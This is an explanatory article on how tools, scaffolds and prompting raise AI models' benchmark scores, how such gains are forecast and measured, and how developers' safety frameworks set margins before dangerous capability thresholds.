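Gains from different additions are hard to compare, because 10 more points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than 10 more points on a coding test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount.

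Suppose that a model trained with compute *C* scores 40% alone and 55% with a search tool. If a similar model without search would need compute *C*′ to score 55%, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If *C*′ is five times *C*, the gain is 5. The figure applies to one benchmark and one family of models, and it assumes that developers spend training compute efficiently in both cases.

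Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could usually give only a lower bound based on published results. Toolformer, the small model that learned to call a calculator and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or 21 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so matching Toolformer without tools would take more than 20 times its compute. Teaching it to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of the original training.

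This bound combines the effect of the tools with that of the extra training. On the ASDiv word problems, the extra training brought Toolformer, the smaller model, level with GPT-3 even with its tool calls disabled (14.8% against 14.0%). The calculator then raised Toolformer's score to 40.4%. The full gain on arithmetic could be far above 20, but the comparison included no larger model that scored high enough to measure it.

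The study sorted additions into five kinds. For each kind, the table gives an example, the extra training as a share of the original training, and the cost of running the improved system as a multiple of the original system's cost.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT's browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | 1× |
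| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that hands subtasks to copies of itself | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80× |
| Choosing a solution | A second model that rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Better training data | Explanations written by a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |

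Most of the additions improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Several of them did this by using far more computation on each answer. An addition equivalent to 20 times the training compute doesn't make a model as capable overall as one actually trained with that much, because more training improves many more skills than a calculator does.

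These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so adding them again would help much less. New estimates are also harder to make, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models.

### Trying to forecast the gains

Risk assessors need to know how quickly such gains build up after a model is released. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, extended the 2023 data to look for a trend over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient, and said that their very rough estimates involved a good deal of guesswork.

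One obstacle was that Eli and Joel didn't know how well different additions combine. If three additions each improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, together they could match 125 times the compute if the gains multiply, but only 5 times if all three fix the same failures. Another obstacle was that the available results came mostly from tests of general skills, while a risk assessment depends on how much an addition helps with dangerous tasks. They called for experiments on both questions.

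Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, instead forecast benchmark scores directly. They tested 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold. The best known public scaffold for the same model solved 62.2%, which is 3.3 times the odds of success. The gap reflects the extra computation and benchmark-specific prompts that the best scaffolds typically used, as well as a better agent loop.

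The researchers therefore made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. Both predicted the scores of future models in two steps. A straight line related the release date *t* of leading models to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. An S-shaped curve then turned the rating into a score:

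$$\text{rating} = c\,t + d, \qquad \text{log-odds}(\text{score}) = e \times \text{rating} + f$$

Together, the two steps make the log-odds of the leading score rise in a straight line over time. On older benchmarks, this method's predictions of leading models' scores were off by about 10 points on average.

For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The high-elicitation forecast was fairly accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, scored 80.8%, about 6 points below the prediction, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). Pimpale and colleagues expected the leading score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from October 2025 to September 2027. By June, R&D World's table listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%, so a model passed 90% at most about three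 months after the central estimate.

The low-elicitation forecast is harder to judge, because a fair check would require running the leading models of January 2026 in the original simple scaffold, with the same limits. The forecast was probably too low. It implied that the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds would grow from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 33 points in January 2026 (from 1.2 to 1.7 in log-odds), but AISI's results suggest that the gap has narrowed since late 2024.

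On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put much less work into scaffolds for it. A small measured gap can therefore mean that few people have tried to widen it, as is probably true for many dangerous tasks.

### When new tools make an agent worse

These forecasts track the best results, so they leave out additions that didn't help. In ordinary use, an agent may have to work with whatever tools its company adds, and some will hinder it.

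Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* measures how an agent's performance changes as its scaffold expands in stages. Each stage keeps everything from the one before and adds tools, specialist agents or *skills*, which are reusable instructions for a type of work. The benchmark has 802 tasks in 17 such sequences. After an expansion, agents sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved, although their weights had not changed. In the worst case, adding specialist agents lowered performance on earlier tasks by 34.7%. A model can choose wrongly in more ways when it has more tools, and additional agents increase the work of delegating and coordinating.

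The 34.7% fall is the largest that Salesforce Research reports, so a typical expansion would do less harm. The researchers also tested agents that keep notes or other lessons from earlier tasks. The methods that best preserved old abilities often made an agent slower to benefit from new tools.

Tools can also change or disappear. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, built simulated services in 42 fields and then renamed, split, merged or retired some of their tools over six versions. They checked that every underlying function remained available, so a task possible in the first version was still possible in the last.

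The most successful system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 42.3% of the tasks, compared with 31.7% for GPT-5.5 without Codex. The low scores don't show how much the changes reduced performance, because the tasks were hard to begin with. A separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 helps explain the failures. The model did better when the researchers gave it only the relevant, current tools, but telling it the best order to use them in didn't help further. Its main difficulties were finding the right tools in a large collection and using them correctly.

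Qiao and colleagues also tested four methods that let an agent write skills from its own experience. All four raised the success rate in the first version, but in the third and fifth, one of them, AutoSkill, had a lower success rate than the same model with no skills. Saved instructions can keep sending an agent to a tool that no longer exists or is no longer the best choice.

Updating the skills piece by piece worked better than leaving them alone or rebuilding them for each version. With GPT-5.5, success rates averaged 40.8% with piecemeal updates, 39.6% with the original skills and 39.0% with rebuilt ones. Chance could explain differences this small, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also did best with piecemeal updates, by 2 to 3 points.

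A retest with current tools can produce a lower score than the original test. For a company that relies on the agent, this is a real loss of performance. A risk assessor shouldn't treat it as a loss of capability, because someone who wants the higher score can usually remove the extra tools.

### How far published tests lag behind

Many published results are out of date from the start. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers, nearly all published between 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to extract details from the abstracts and, for 4,766 papers, from the full text. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. For this they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and is scaled so that GPT-5 scores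 150.

The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. (An earlier version of the audit, which Starace cites, gave a median of 10.85.) The gap has grown by about 4 points a year. In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older, though the researchers inferred most of these cases from a mention of "ChatGPT" with no version given.

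The gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the full-text papers give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place about six months before publication. Among 746 papers with a stated date, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may not be typical, since medical papers were much more likely than coding papers to give a date, but the gap at the time of testing could be well below 10 points.

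Readers face a larger gap than the testers did, because the best models improve while a paper awaits publication. When Gringras and Salahshoor used the publication date for papers with no stated test date, the median gap rose to 14.84 points.

The index compares models, so it doesn't capture outdated scaffolds or missing tools. The papers rarely give enough information to assess either. Of the full-text papers that tested a model capable of using tools, 5.6% disclosed whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

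Gringras and Salahshoor chain together nine changes that lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%, to illustrate how the effects of old models and weak elicitation could add up. The illustration is only rough, because they estimated six of the nine effects from loosely related comparisons, and the three they measured directly also involved switching to an older model.

These lags don't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong, since a newer model with better tools might fail the same task. But the conclusions in about half of the abstracts were about AI in general instead of the model tested. A reader who wants to know what current systems can do would need a new test.

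### What developers and regulators require

Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers allow for later gains with a *safety buffer*, introducing safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold buffer, measured in training compute adjusted for better algorithms. That is small compared with the gains in the 2023 survey, where a single addition often improved performance on the tasks it helped with as much as using five to 20 times the training compute would have.

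Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for its buffer in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation. A model also needed a new assessment after a fourfold increase in adjusted compute.

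Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. The July 2026 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) has neither a numerical margin nor the compute rule. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it covers all its publicly available models and argues for its conclusions about them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers these reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

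OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI plans to combine cheap, frequent tests with more thorough, less frequent ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

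The table compares these rules with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Rules | Elicitation | Margin | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | State-of-the-art methods that at least match what misusers could realistically do | Required, with no set size; must allow for later gains and weak elicitation | Updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
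| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no set method | No number | Risk Report every three to six months, and sooner for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Any one round counts as a lower bound | No number | Frequent cheap tests and occasional thorough ones |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Scaffolding and other additions that users are likely to build | Alert levels set below the dangerous level, with no fixed distance | Regular tests, more often if progress outpaces the buffer |

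None of these rules gives a number for the margin. They also differ in how well they would catch an old model that improves through new access. The EU Code lists changes in tools and inference compute among the events that can prompt a lighter round of testing. Anthropic's early updates depend on a more capable model, so if a new scaffold greatly improved an existing model, the policy as worded would let the company wait for the next scheduled report. The policy also doesn't require the company to rerun old tests with new tools.

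Developers sometimes apply a margin without calling it one. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that Critical is the higher of the company's two levels, for capabilities that could create new routes to severe harm. Similarly, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and decided to publish a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. Taking precautions when a company can't rule out a danger leaves some room for error, but outsiders can't tell how much.

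### Working out a margin

Suppose a developer would consider a system dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of restricted tasks. The developer tests a model today, will test it again in six months, and expects that better tools and scaffolds could triple the odds of success by then. Opus 4.6's advice alone multiplied Haiku 4.5's odds on BrowseComp by 2.9, so tripling is not an extreme assumption.

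Let *d* be the dangerous score and *m* the factor by which the odds could grow before the next test. The developer should introduce safeguards once the model reaches a score *a*, where

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{d}{1-d}$$

A score of 60% means odds of 1.5. Dividing by 3 gives odds of 0.5, or a score of 33%. A model that scores 40% today would therefore need safeguards now, because tripling its odds would raise its score to 67%, above 60%.

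The developer also has to allow for chance. With 200 tasks, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. To be 95% confident that the model's true score is below 33%, the developer would need a measured score of about 28% or less.

A developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin. If the odds grow at a steady rate and triple in six months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months. The developer could then wait until the score reached 46%, though this figure doesn't include an allowance for chance. More frequent tests help only if they are as thorough as less frequent ones, and Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals suggests that they may not be.

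The next table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | *m* | Score at which safeguards start |
|---|---|---|
| No later gain | 1 | 60% |
| The odds double before the next test | 2 | 43% |
| The odds triple before the next test | 3 | 33% |
| The odds triple, and today's scaffold is as weak as the simple one in Pimpale and colleagues' test | 10 | 13% |
| The odds triple every six months for two years | 81 | 2% |

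### Are large margins arbitrary?

The argument for a large margin is that later improvements can cost little and come from many people. Only a few companies can train a leading model, but many people can write a scaffold or connect a tool, and the developer may not hear about it. Early tests also tend to miss capabilities on tasks that few people have worked on, as may have happened with Cybench. If a developer underestimates these gains, it may learn of the mistake only after someone has misused the model.

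The table also shows why people object. A model that scores 20% would need safeguards under the last two assumptions but not the first three, and each assumption is defensible in some situation. If nobody can justify one value of *m* over another, the choice of *m* affects the outcome more than the test does. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure. Too large a margin can also lead to unnecessary safeguards, and safeguards can block harmless work, as Fable 5's classifiers did with some exam questions.

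The objection is a good reason to distrust a fixed number for every model and task, but a weaker reason to have no number. Anyone who decides that a model is far enough from a threshold has made some assumption about later gains, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to challenge. A developer could also improve a stated value of *m* at each assessment by rerunning an older model with current tools and comparing the actual growth in its odds with the earlier prediction. This would require a full record of the original test conditions and continued access to the old model.

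The right margin also depends on whether the developer can act later. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards after a worrying retest, so the margin has to cover only what people might add before those safeguards are in place. Once the weights are public or stolen, nobody can recall them, and the margin has to cover everything that people might add for as long as the model remains useful. Under the table's last assumption, that would rule out releasing the weights of any model that scores above 2%. Few people would trust a two-year extrapolation enough to apply that rule. A decision to publish weights would also need other evidence, such as whether similar models are already public and how much the best current scaffolds improve them.
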